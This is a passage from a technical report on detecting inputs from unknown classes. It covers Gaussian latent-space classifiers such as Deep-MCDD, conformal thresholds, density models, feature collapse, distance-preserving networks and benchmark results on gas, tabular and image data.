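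Training can partly compensate, because one loss term penalises examples that fail the test for their own class. The network can respond by shrinking $\sigma_k$ or by packing a class more tightly than a Gaussian with that deviation. Chudasama and colleagues say that the rule accepts only highly confident inputs, and that this is why softmax is slightly more accurate on known classes. The difference on the gas data was only 0.01 percentage points. If their accuracy counts rejections as errors, the rule can't have rejected many examples of known gases there. Their detection measures compare scores without this cut-off, so they don't test it.

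### Why the radius needs held-out data

Using the chi-squared radius would avoid such rules, but in many dimensions it is very sensitive to errors in the estimated spread. If new members of a class have a standard deviation 10% larger than the fitted one, their squared distances are 21% larger. The share of members outside the 95% radius then rises from 5% to 7.5% in one dimension, and to 47% in 128 dimensions.

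Spreads measured on training data are too small partly because the network has fitted those examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) measured variance within classes relative to variance between them, and found that in many settings training vectors collapsed towards their class means but test vectors did not. Larger training sets weakened the collapse on training data and strengthened it on test data, so the gap between the two should shrink with more training data.

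The second reason applies even if the network never saw the examples. A covariance matrix adapts to the particular sample behind it. For $n$ Gaussian examples in $d$ dimensions, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is about

$$d\ \text{ for the examples used in the fit,}\qquad \frac{n}{n-d}\,d\ \text{ for new ones.}$$

With 2,000 examples and 128 dimensions, the difference is 7%, but it raises the rejection rate at the 95% radius to about 14%. Using a single variance per class, as in Deep-MCDD, largely avoids this second problem because it leaves so little to fit.

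In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took a trained network that recognises coughs in audio recordings and left its weights unchanged. They fitted one Gaussian to the latent vectors of correctly detected coughs in half of a dataset, then tested on the other half. The average distance of correctly detected coughs was 30.8 in the first half and 44.7 in the second. A rejection threshold tuned on the first half gave an F1 score of 82% there but 34% on the second.

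Solkhan and colleagues conclude that such thresholds do not transfer between splits of the data, but the formula suggests a more specific cause, the estimation of the covariance. The test half contained 1,899 correctly detected coughs, so the other half probably had about as many. If the latent vectors have 960 dimensions, a common size for this type of network, the formula gives distances of about 31 and 44, which would account for nearly the whole gap. A third split, used only to set the threshold, should largely fix the problem.

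Many systems set the threshold on separate data. *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025), for example, uses the 95th percentile of distances on a validation set.

*Towards Integrating Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation into the Radiotherapy Workflow* (2024) shows another way to avoid distances that are too small. It trains a group of networks, each on part of the data, and scores each training example only with networks that did not train on it. It then fits Gaussians to these uncertainty scores and takes the threshold from the chi-squared distribution. The scores have one dimension for each type of structure the networks outline, so the threshold is less sensitive to errors in the spread than it would be in a large latent space. The threshold still relies on the scores being roughly Gaussian.

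### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration turns the held-out percentile into a guarantee that needs no Gaussian assumption. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set aside $n$ known inputs that played no part in training and compute their confidence scores. For a new input $x$, they calculate

$$u(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: S(x_i)\le S(x)\}}{n+1},$$

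where $\#$ counts the held-out inputs that score no higher than the new one. The detector rejects $x$ if $u(x)\le\alpha$.

Suppose $n=99$ and $\alpha=0.05$. The detector rejects an input if its score is among the five lowest when ranked with the 99 held-out scores. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the chance of a false rejection is 5%. This is true for classes of any shape, even if the score is poor at detecting unknown classes.

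The guarantee covers only the rejection rate for known inputs. If the score were a random number unrelated to the input, the detector would still reject 5% of known inputs, but it would accept 95% of unknown ones. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) puts this in terms of hypothesis testing, where controlling false rejections often reduces the power to detect real differences. Improving that power requires a better score or a better latent space from which to compute it.

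The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the true rejection rate for any one set can be higher or lower. Its standard deviation across calibration sets is 2.2 percentage points with 99 held-out inputs and 0.7 with 999. Bates and colleagues therefore construct a stricter version that controls the rate for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets, though it sometimes detects fewer outliers.

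They also warn against pooling the results for many inputs as if they were independent, because they all depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's method, a standard test for whether a batch contains any outliers, can then raise too many false alarms. For a large batch three times the size of the calibration set, the false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of 5%.

Combining several detectors has a similar drawback. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) calibrates three detectors to reject at most 5% of known inputs each, and offers a filter that accepts an input only if all three do. The 5% limit still holds for each detector, but the filter could reject up to 15% of known inputs.

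An average rejection rate over all known inputs can hide large differences between groups. In the liver study, the healthy samples that looked most anomalous included tissue with little stored glycogen and tissue at the edge of the slice. A detector would reject such samples far more often than other healthy tissue.

Calibrating each class separately removes the differences between classes. If a system accepts an input whenever at least one class does, it rejects at most 5% of each known class on average, because a member's own class accepts it 95% of the time. This guarantee fails if the system checks only the predicted class, as the drone and liver systems do, because a misclassified member is then compared with the wrong threshold. Each class also needs at least 19 held-out examples, because with fewer, $u$ can never fall to 0.05 and the class accepts every input.

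All these guarantees hold only if the held-out data resemble the known inputs that arrive later. The gas sensors drifted over 36 months, so a threshold calibrated on data from the first few months might reject much more than 5% of ethanol measurements from the last few.

### The nearest class or all classes

The scores so far mostly use the nearest class. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue for a sum over all of them. Their score, GEM, keeps the fitted Gaussians with a tied covariance and replaces the minimum distance by

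$$S_{\text{GEM}}(x)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12D_k^2(z)\big),$$

where $D_k$ is now the Mahalanobis distance. If the classes really are Gaussian with this covariance and are equally common, this is the log-density of all known data, apart from a constant. For unequal classes, Morteza and Li weight each term by the class's frequency.

The sum makes little difference in practice. As with the energy score, it exceeds its largest term by at most $\log K$, or 4.6 for 100 classes, and only reaches that limit when an input is equally far from every class. By comparison, half the squared distance of a class's own members has a standard deviation of 8 in 128 dimensions. The sum also favours inputs that lie between classes, where unknown inputs may well fall.

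| Known data | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis distance | 36.96% | 93.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | GEM | 37.21% | 93.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis distance | 57.01% | 82.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | GEM | 57.03% | 82.67% |

*Averages over six collections of unknown images.*

Morteza and Li emphasise that GEM's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 16.57 percentage points lower than the energy score's. The nearest-class distance has the same advantage over the energy score, so the gain comes from using Gaussian distances instead of logits.

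Under its assumptions, GEM provably makes the same decisions as an ideal detector, defined here as a threshold on the true density of the known data. This follows almost directly from the formula. Such a threshold is the best possible rule only when unknown inputs are spread evenly. Further results also assume that unknown inputs form one Gaussian with the same covariance as the known classes. Under these assumptions, detection improves as the unknown centre moves away from the class centres, and gets worse with more classes or more dimensions.

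Their simulations agree. Dimensions that don't help separate known from unknown inputs make detection harder because they add noise to the distance, as they do with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. If the unknown centre is 10 standard deviations from a class centre, the average gap in squared distance between known and unknown inputs is 7.1 standard deviations in 100 dimensions but only 2.2 in 1,000, even though every class is perfectly Gaussian.

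The theorems are less informative about error rates than the simulations are. They bound the difference between the average values of $e^{S_{\text{GEM}}}$ for known and unknown inputs. In 128 dimensions, a class's own term averages $2^{-64}$ over its members, more than 300 million times its value for a typical member. A few members unusually close to the centre account for most of that average, so it gives little information about how many inputs fall on either side of a threshold.

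## Density models of the input, and unknown classes that land inside a sphere

The number of unknown inputs a detector catches depends on where the network places them in its latent space. A detector can avoid this dependence by modeling the density of the input itself, such as the pixels of an image or the 128 numbers of a gas measurement. However, density models of images also have a serious problem, and part of it applies to latent spaces too.

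### House numbers that look more probable than the training data

Two kinds of deep network give an exact density for an input. An autoregressive model predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the resulting probabilities. A normalising flow uses an invertible function $g$ to turn the input into a vector of the same size, and learns $g$ so that the training data come out roughly as a standard Gaussian. With $p_Z$ as that Gaussian, the density of an input is

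$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(g(x))+\log\Big|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\Big|.$$

The last term measures how much $g$ stretches the space around $x$. It is the volume term that Deep SVDD leaves out.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so the log-density of the house numbers was higher by about 3,300 bits on average. A flow trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher density than new clothing images. An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder had the same problem,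 and averaging five flows did not help. Images of a single colour had the highest density.

The volume term does not fully explain why house numbers get a higher density. The Gaussian part of the formula correctly gave them a slightly lower density, and the volume term more than made up the difference. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, it still gave house numbers a higher density.

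Their explanation uses only means and variances. House numbers and CIFAR-10 images have similar average pixel values, but in the three colour channels the variance of the house numbers is only 79% to 89% of the CIFAR-10 variance. Approximating the log-density by a quadratic around the shared mean gives

$$\mathbb E_{\text{unknown}}[\log p]-\mathbb E_{\text{known}}[\log p]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\big(H(\Sigma_{\text{unknown}}-\Sigma_{\text{known}})\big),$$

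where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the log-density at the mean. For a constant-volume flow with a Gaussian latent density, the curvature is negative, so the data with the smaller variance get the higher density whatever the flow's parameters are. This fits two other observations. A flow trained on house numbers did not favour CIFAR-10 images, and fading images towards grey raised their density. The quadratic approximation is crude, though, and the calculation does not cover flows whose volume term varies.

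Suppose known inputs follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and unknown inputs have the same mean but a variance of 0.8 in each dimension. The squared distance from the mean averages 3,072 for known inputs, with a standard deviation of 78, and about 2,458 for unknown ones. Nearly every unknown input is closer to the mean than nearly every known one, so even a perfect model of the known data assigns it a higher density.

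A typicality test, which also rejects inputs whose density is unusually high, would work in this example, but not if the unknown inputs had the same typical density as the known ones.

### Dividing out the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to parts of the input that carry little information about its class in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In their model of clothing images, an image's density had a correlation of 0.85 with its number of black background pixels. In a model of bacterial DNA, the density depended on the share of the letters G and C. An unknown input with an easily predicted background can therefore get a high density regardless of the object in front of it.

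Their remedy uses a second model $p_0$, trained on the same data after random changes to some of the pixels or letters. Changing 10% to 20% of them usually worked best. The changes destroy much of the detail that identifies a class but leave the general statistics of the background. The score is

$$S_{\text{LR}}(x)=\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

Suppose a known image has a log-density of −5,900, with −5,000 from the background and −900 from the object. An unknown image has a log-density of −5,000, with −4,000 from the background and −1,000 from the object, so the density alone ranks it as more familiar. If the second model gives the same background terms but object terms of −1,100 for the known image and −1,020 for the unknown one, the log ratios are 200 and 20, which correctly rank the known image as more familiar.

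| Known data | Unknown data | AUROC of the density | AUROC of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| DNA of 10 classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 | DNA of 60 classes discovered after 2016 | 62.6% | 75.5% |

The bacteria are the hardest test because the unknown classes are often close relatives of the known ones. Detection improved with genetic distance from the known classes. On this test, the Mahalanobis score on a trained classifier had an AUROC of only 52.5%.

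*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects that the method needs an extra model with two settings to tune, and that both models must describe the background equally well. In the example above, a 5% error in the unknown image's background term would shift its ratio by 200, more than the gap between the two images. Ren and colleagues tuned the settings on unknown data, though not the same unknown data as in the test. For CIFAR-10, they used grey versions of its own images. The relative Mahalanobis distance method later used the same subtraction, with Gaussians fitted in a latent space.

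### Densities depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the problem would remain even if a model matched the true density exactly. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when the input is rescaled by different amounts in different places. Whether a measurement is anomalous should not depend on the scale used to record it.

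For example, suppose a sensor reading $x$ is positive with density $e^{-x}$. A reading of 0.01 has a density of 0.99 and a reading of 5 has a density of 0.0067, so 5 looks much more anomalous. Taking the logarithm of the reading loses no information, but it changes the density to $x e^{-x}$. This is 0.0099 for the first reading and 0.034 for the second, so 0.01 now looks more anomalous than 5.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, an invertible change of coordinates can give every point any density we choose, as long as the chosen densities stay above some fixed positive minimum. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives examples in which such a change moves the anomalies into a high-density region, so a search for low-density points misses them.

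A second result is closer to the methods in this report, which aim for a Gaussian in particular. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the densities of a typical point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The proof first transforms the data to be uniform. It then draws a disc around the midpoint of the two points and rotates the space inside it, by half a turn at the radius of the two points and by less and less towards the edge. This swaps the two points and keeps the distribution uniform. Undoing the first transformation then restores the original distribution.

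Suppose a class's latent vectors already follow its Gaussian exactly. Adding such a map to the end of the network leaves the class's average Deep-MCDD pull term unchanged, because that average depends only on the distribution of the latent vectors. Yet the map moves one latent vector from near the centre to the edge and another from the edge to the centre. A perfect fit to the Gaussian therefore doesn't determine which inputs get a low density. Training is unlikely to produce such a map, so the theorem limits what a good fit can prove but doesn't predict that trained networks will fail.

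A ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Using a ratio requires choosing the second density, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. A threshold on a single density also relies on a guess, that anomalies are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates. In a latent space, training determines those coordinates from the known classes alone.

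### A third gas that the network cannot see

The main objection to trained spheres is that the loss constrains only where the training inputs go, so the network can map an unfamiliar input to the same latent vectors as familiar ones. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) call this feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*.

For example, a classifier might use two sensors to tell two known gases apart. The first sensor averages −3 for the first gas and 3 for the second, with a variance of 1 for each. The second sensor responds to neither gas, so its readings are noise with mean 0 and variance 1. A third gas, absent from training, gives the same readings as the second gas on the first sensor, but about 20 on the second sensor.

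Two example networks have class means at $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$ and standard deviations of 1, but one outputs both readings, $(x_1,x_2)$, and the other outputs $(x_1,0)$.

| | Outputs both readings | Ignores the second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Average pull term on known gases | 1 | 0.5 |
| Posterior of the correct class | the same | the same |
| $D_k$ of the third gas at $(3,20)$ | 200 | 0 |
| AUROC for the third gas | practically 100% | 50% |

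Deep-MCDD's loss is lower for the network that can't detect the third gas. If the network scales the second reading by a fraction $s$, the average pull term is $\tfrac12(1+s^2)$, so gradient descent reduces $s$ towards zero. A conformal threshold would still meet its guarantee of rejecting only 5% of the known gases, but it would accept 95% of the third gas.

Cross-entropy alone gives the two networks the same loss, because the second reading cancels from the posterior. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favors the network that does not use the second reading. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a linear network. Weights that respond to anything other than the difference between the classes add to the penalty without helping classification, so the best network drops them. Shifting the input in any of the dropped directions then leaves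 the latent vector unchanged.

Discarding a feature is sometimes right. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a similar example, in which a second feature is 1,000 standard deviations from normal. A doctor would want to know about such a value if it came from a medical test, but it is right for the classifier to ignore it if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet. We can't tell from the training data which case applies.

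A generative model of the whole input can't discard features so easily. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, point out that an ordinary classifier gets little further training signal once a few features fit the labels, whereas a model of $p(x\mid y)$ must account for everything in $x$. They trained such models for each class and classified with Bayes' rule. On bird photographs whose backgrounds usually match the label, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group rose from 32.2% to 79.4%. They tested accuracy under changed conditions but not the rejection of unknown classes, and their image classifier must run the network many times for each class. Deep-MCDD is also generative, but it models latent vectors, which the network can simplify. Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning also trains the network to reconstruct the input, which somewhat encourages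 it to keep other features.

### Whether the empty space catches unknown inputs

Lee, Yu and Yu anticipate this objection, arguing that a good choice of $\nu$ puts the class Gaussians far apart, so unknown inputs are "more likely to be located in the rest of the space". Almost all of the volume does lie outside the class spheres. In 128 dimensions, five equal spheres inside a ball of twice their radius would occupy less than one part in $10^{37}$ of the ball's volume. If unknown latent vectors were spread evenly over the ball, a detector would almost never accept one.

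The measured rates are very different from that. On the gas data, Deep-MCDD rejected at least 94% of the unknown gas in every run, at a threshold that accepted 85% of known measurements. But in its worst run on DriveDiagnosis, it rejected only 28% of unknown inputs, so 72% landed inside the spheres.

Pulling classes together may make this worse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network, described below, that draws each CIFAR-10 image towards a class centre. Without a safeguard against feature collapse, its AUROC on house numbers was 86.1%, against 90.6% for an ordinary softmax network. They suspect that because images within a class vary so much, the network learns to send very different images to the same centre. The result varied by about three points between runs, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

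### Networks that preserve distances

If the trouble is that different inputs get the same latent vector, one remedy is to make the network keep different inputs apart. The usual condition is that for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ and any two inputs,

$$L_1\|x-x'\|\le\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L_2\|x-x'\|.$$

The upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from having large effects, and the lower limit rules out feature collapse. With $L_1=0.5$, the third gas at $(3,20)$ would have to land at least 10 units from a known measurement at $(3,0)$.

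The network of van Amersfoort and colleagues, called DUQ, scores an input by its closeness to the nearest class centre,

$$K_k(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|W_kf(x)-c_k\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $W_k$ is a learned matrix for class $k$, $n$ is the length of the centre $c_k$, and $\sigma$ sets the scale. The loss raises $K_k$ for the correct class and lowers it for the others, and a running average of the latent vectors updates the centres. To keep the network sensitive to its input, DUQ adds the penalty

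$$\lambda\Big(\big\|\nabla_x\textstyle\sum_kK_k(x)\big\|^2-1\Big)^2,$$

which grows if the scores change too quickly with the input or too slowly.

In distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the penalty raised AUROC from 86.1% to 92.7%, about the same as the 93.3% from an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. Each pass through the training data took 103 seconds instead of 27, nearly as long as for the ensemble. Once trained, DUQ is about four times faster than the ensemble. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose $\lambda$ without unknown data, by checking how well the score picked out misclassified images in a validation set.

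They call their explanation of the penalty speculative, and the two-sensor example shows why. The gradient can have length 1 while pointing entirely along the first sensor, so the network can satisfy the penalty and still ignore the second. The penalty also seems hard to use on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with the penalty failed to reach reasonable accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

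A more systematic approach limits each layer. Many networks consist of residual blocks, which compute $x+r(x)$, so that each block adds a correction to its input. If $r$ changes by at most a fraction $c<1$ of any change in $x$, then

$$(1-c)\|x-x'\|\le\|x+r(x)-x'-r(x')\|\le(1+c)\|x-x'\|.$$

Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit by scaling down any weight matrix that can stretch a vector too much. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces SNGP, which combines spectral normalisation with a new output layer that approximates a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty rises with distance from the training data, measured here in the latent space. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of user requests, some of them out of scope, SNGP was competitive with an ensemble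 and kept the speed of a single network.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c=0.5$ and ten blocks, the lower limit is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, so two inputs 20 units apart might end up only 0.02 apart. The condition also can't hold for all inputs if the latent space has fewer dimensions than the input, because a continuous map into fewer dimensions must send some different inputs to the same point. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer account of SNGP, points out that real data usually lie near a surface of much lower dimension. This helps with known inputs, but an unknown input may lie off the surface.

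Liu and colleagues also assume that distance between inputs is meaningful, though two photographs of the same deer can differ more in their pixels than a photograph of a deer and one of a horse. They argue that the two limits together favour meaningful distances, but the formula doesn't distinguish the medical test from the distant planet.

Distance preservation also makes it harder to form compact classes. If two ethanol measurements are 40 units apart and $L_1=0.5$, their latent vectors must be at least 20 units apart, however strongly the loss pulls them towards one centre. Deep-MCDD with a strict lower limit would need either large spheres or classes whose inputs were already close together.

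DDU, a third method of this kind, does not pull latent vectors towards the centres. According to *probly* (2026), a software library for measuring uncertainty, DDU trains a softmax classifier with residual blocks and spectral normalisation, then fits a Gaussian to the latent vectors of each class. As in GEM, the density of the whole mixture measures how unfamiliar an input is. The spread of the softmax probabilities measures how ambiguous the input is between known classes. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification* reports an AUROC of 89.6% for DDU on house numbers, compared with 82.9% for an ensemble. DUQ averaged 88.7% when trained with spectral normalisation instead of the gradient penalty, but its results varied by more than six points.

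DDU adds little computation, but it needs a suitable network. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that the reliability of all these single-network methods is sensitive to architecture and training choices.

### Nearest neighbours and earlier layers

An unknown input can also land inside a sphere because the sphere is a poor description of the class. A nearest-neighbour score needs no assumption about shape. It is minus the distance $r_m(z)$ from the latent vector to its $m$-th nearest training vector. The number of training vectors in a small ball, divided by its volume, estimates the density there:

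$$\hat p(z)=\frac{m}{N\,V_d\,r_m(z)^d},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Ranking inputs by distance therefore ranks them by estimated density. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, a nearest-neighbour score would reject the earlier example of an unknown input in the gap between two groups of one class, because the nearest training vectors are several units away.

This score requires storing the training vectors and searching them for each input. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and 2,048 latent dimensions, the vectors take about 10 gigabytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the class means and a tied covariance. The score also can't recover a feature the network has discarded. If the network ignores the second sensor, the third gas's latent vectors land among the training vectors of the second gas.

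Earlier layers may still contain information that the last layer has lost. In *Joint Distribution across Representation Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fit a mixture of Gaussians at several layers and estimate how often known inputs pass from each cluster in one layer to each cluster in the next. The method treats an input as suspect if its vectors are improbable or if it takes an unusual route through the clusters. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, known images took many different routes, while images of house numbers mostly took a few. Excluding one competitor that requires retraining, the method had the best AUROC in 33 of 35 comparisons. It assumes that the useful feature survives at least to the first layer it models.

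### Training on examples of the unknown

Outlier exposure gives the network a direct reason to keep features that separate known inputs from others. Besides the labelled data, the network trains on a collection of outliers, for which the target is an equal probability for each of the $K$ known classes:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{classification}}-\frac{\lambda}{K}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K\log P(k\mid x)\Big].$$

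In the two-sensor example, training with outliers that have high readings on the second sensor would penalize a model for ignoring that sensor. Nalisnick and colleagues note that training with outliers also reduced the problem with house numbers in an autoregressive density model.

The method assumes that the outliers differ from the known data in the same features as the unknown inputs that arrive later. Ren and colleagues tested a version that uses randomly altered training data as the outliers. With clothing as the known data and handwritten digits as the unknown, the AUROC of the highest softmax probability rose from 73.4% to 90.4%. For the bacteria it rose only from 63.4% to 66.9%, perhaps because random mutations don't closely resemble the DNA of a related species. A separate classifier trained only to tell clothing from altered clothing scored 45.5% on the digits, slightly worse than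 guessing.

Collected outliers also complicate evaluation. They are supposed to have no overlap with the unknown test data, but Xu and colleagues object that nobody has clearly defined "no overlap". If the outliers are very similar to the test data, the test measures how well the network recognizes a class it has in effect already seen.

### Borrowing discarded features from a teacher

Yang and colleagues studied classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as microscope slides or satellite pictures. Features that distinguish slides from other images are the same for every class, so they don't help the classifier tell the classes apart, and training can discard them. In six of their eight datasets, the latent vectors of a ResNet-50 varied in about as many directions as there were classes, out of 2,048 available. A classifier trained on slides may then fail to detect that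 an input isn't a slide.

Their remedy, teacher-guided training, uses DINOv2, an image network that learned from a wide variety of pictures without labels. Let $u(x)$ be its latent vector, $\bar u$ the average over the training data, and $P$ the projection onto the directions in which the class averages differ. The target is what remains after removing those directions:

$$u_{\text{rest}}(x)=(I-P)\big(u(x)-\bar u\big).$$

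While the new network learns to classify, a small extra set of layers learns to predict the direction of $u_{\text{rest}}(x)$ from the network's latent vector. This forces the network to keep information that classification alone would discard. Yang and colleagues remove the teacher and the extra layers after training, so the detector is no slower.

They tested two kinds of unknown images, those from other domains and those from held-out classes in the same domain. Their version of FPR95 treats unknown images as the positive class, so it is the share of known images that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones.

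| Score | Other domains, ordinary training | Other domains, with teacher | Same domain, ordinary training | Same domain, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 51.3% | 42.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% |
| Energy | 52.7% | 41.7% | 73.9% | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |

*Known images rejected when the detector catches 95% of unknown ones, averaged over eight datasets; lower is better.*

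Scoring the teacher's own latent vectors by Mahalanobis distance worked far better on other domains (1.1%) but worse on the same domain (81.2%). Features that identify an image as a microscope slide don't necessarily separate one type of tissue from another. Held-out classes within one domain are the closest match to the sixth gas. In that setting, even the best combination for ResNet-50 wrongly rejected 59% of known images. Yang and colleagues describe this case as largely unsolved.

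They also tried supervised contrastive learning, which pulls members of the same class closer together in the latent space. With it, the Mahalanobis score performed worse on both kinds of unknown image, at 32.0% and 80.8%. They did not test Deep-MCDD, but the result is a reason not to rely on compact classes alone.

Teacher-guided training requires no unknown data and slightly improved average classification accuracy, although accuracy fell by 4.1 points on a dataset of yoga poses. Gains were much smaller when the network being trained was itself a DINOv2 model, probably because it had little to learn from such a similar teacher. The method also requires a suitable teacher, which can be downloaded for photographs but may not exist for other data, such as readings from sixteen gas sensors.

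## Measured results on tables, images and malware

The Deep-MCDD loss does not guarantee that unknown inputs fall outside the class spheres, so the method has to be judged by experiment. It did better than its competitors in most of the original tests, but those tests used weak versions of its main rival. Two later systems build on Deep-MCDD, but their results don't establish how much the Gaussians contribute.

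### Deep-MCDD on tables

Lee, Yu and Yu tested Deep-MCDD on four numeric datasets: the gas measurements, DriveDiagnosis, Shuttle, which has 58,000 rows in seven classes, and the handwritten digits of MNIST, with each image treated as a list of 784 pixel values. They held out each class in turn, for 34 runs, and averaged each run over five splits of the known data. All the classifiers had three hidden layers of 128 units. The softmax and Mahalanobis scores came from networks trained with softmax, while Deep-MCDD used its own network with the distance layer.

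| Dataset | Runs | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Deep-MCDD | Runs in which Deep-MCDD was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 6 | 74.3% | 87.7% | 98.0% | 6 |
| Shuttle | 7 | 60.6% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 6 |
| DriveDiagnosis | 11 | 42.5% | 83.8% | 87.0% | 5 |
| Digits as tables | 10 | 73.6% | 72.9% | 88.7% | 9 |

*AUROC averaged over the held-out classes.*

Deep-MCDD had the highest AUROC in 26 runs, the Mahalanobis distance in seven and softmax in one. Deep-MCDD's gains are large on the gas data and the digits. On Shuttle, three of the six wins are by 0.04 percentage points or less, so the two distance methods are practically tied.

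One Shuttle run also shows why AUROC is the safer measure for these tables. With the last class held out, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.00%, meaning that every unknown row scored higher than every known one, yet its AUPR was 99.24%. A test set with about 11,600 known rows and only 13 unknown ones would produce exactly these figures, because precision stays high when almost every row is known. Some of the Shuttle results are therefore based on very few unknown inputs.

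DriveDiagnosis is the only tabular dataset on which Deep-MCDD lost more often than it won. The Mahalanobis distance was best in six of the 11 runs, the same six in which the softmax score did worse than random guessing. In the worst of these, the AUROC was 4.4% for softmax, 84.7% for the Mahalanobis distance and 62.8% for Deep-MCDD.

The softmax and Mahalanobis scores use the same kind of network, so its latent vectors must have contained information that separated these unknown inputs from the known ones. Either Deep-MCDD's training removed that information, or its score did not use it, because a spherical class gives no extra weight to directions in which known inputs hardly vary. Computing a Mahalanobis score from Deep-MCDD's own latent vectors would help distinguish these explanations, but Lee, Yu and Yu do not report one. Deep-MCDD scored clearly higher in the other five runs, by 27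 points in one case, so its average is still higher.

Accuracy on the known classes was within 0.15 percentage points of softmax on the gas data, Shuttle and DriveDiagnosis. On the digits, it averaged 96.6%, compared with 98.0% for softmax, which is about two thirds more errors. The largest drop was three percentage points, when the digit 4 was held out.

Lee, Yu and Yu also compared Deep-MCDD with four simpler methods. Deep SVDD and ALAD, a detector based on reconstruction error, ignore the class labels. Prototypical networks and DeepNCM use the labels but train only for classification by distance, so Lee, Yu and Yu used the distance to the nearest class centre as their detection score. On average, Deep-MCDD detected unknown classes better than all four. The poor results of the two distance classifiers fit the earlier argument that learning to compare distances to different class centres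 does not keep examples close to their own centre. The Gaussian version of Deep-MCDD also beat the soft-boundary version.

### Deep-MCDD on images

For images, Lee, Yu and Yu trained two convolutional networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet, on each of SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The unknown images came from other collections, including small crops from ImageNet and scene pictures from LSUN. There were 18 combinations of network, training dataset and unknown collection.

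| Known data | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Deep-MCDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.7% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 87.4% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.2% | 73.1% | 82.1% |

*AUROC averaged over two networks and three unknown datasets.*

Deep-MCDD had the highest AUROC in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The biggest gain was with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with LSUN as the unknown data, where AUROC was 66.36% for softmax, 67.51% for the Mahalanobis distance and 85.00% for Deep-MCDD. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the average gain over softmax was less than one point.

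Both comparisons that Deep-MCDD lost used CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown data. With the ResNet, AUROC was 88.59% for softmax, 88.65% for the Mahalanobis distance and 86.95% for Deep-MCDD. Yet at the threshold that accepts 85% of known images, Deep-MCDD rejected the most house numbers, 73.2% against 72.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. Its AUPR, with known images as the positive class, was 76.8%, against 82.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. A low AUPR usually means that unknown inputs are common among the highest scores, so some house numbers were probably mapped close to a class centre, where no reasonable threshold would reject them.

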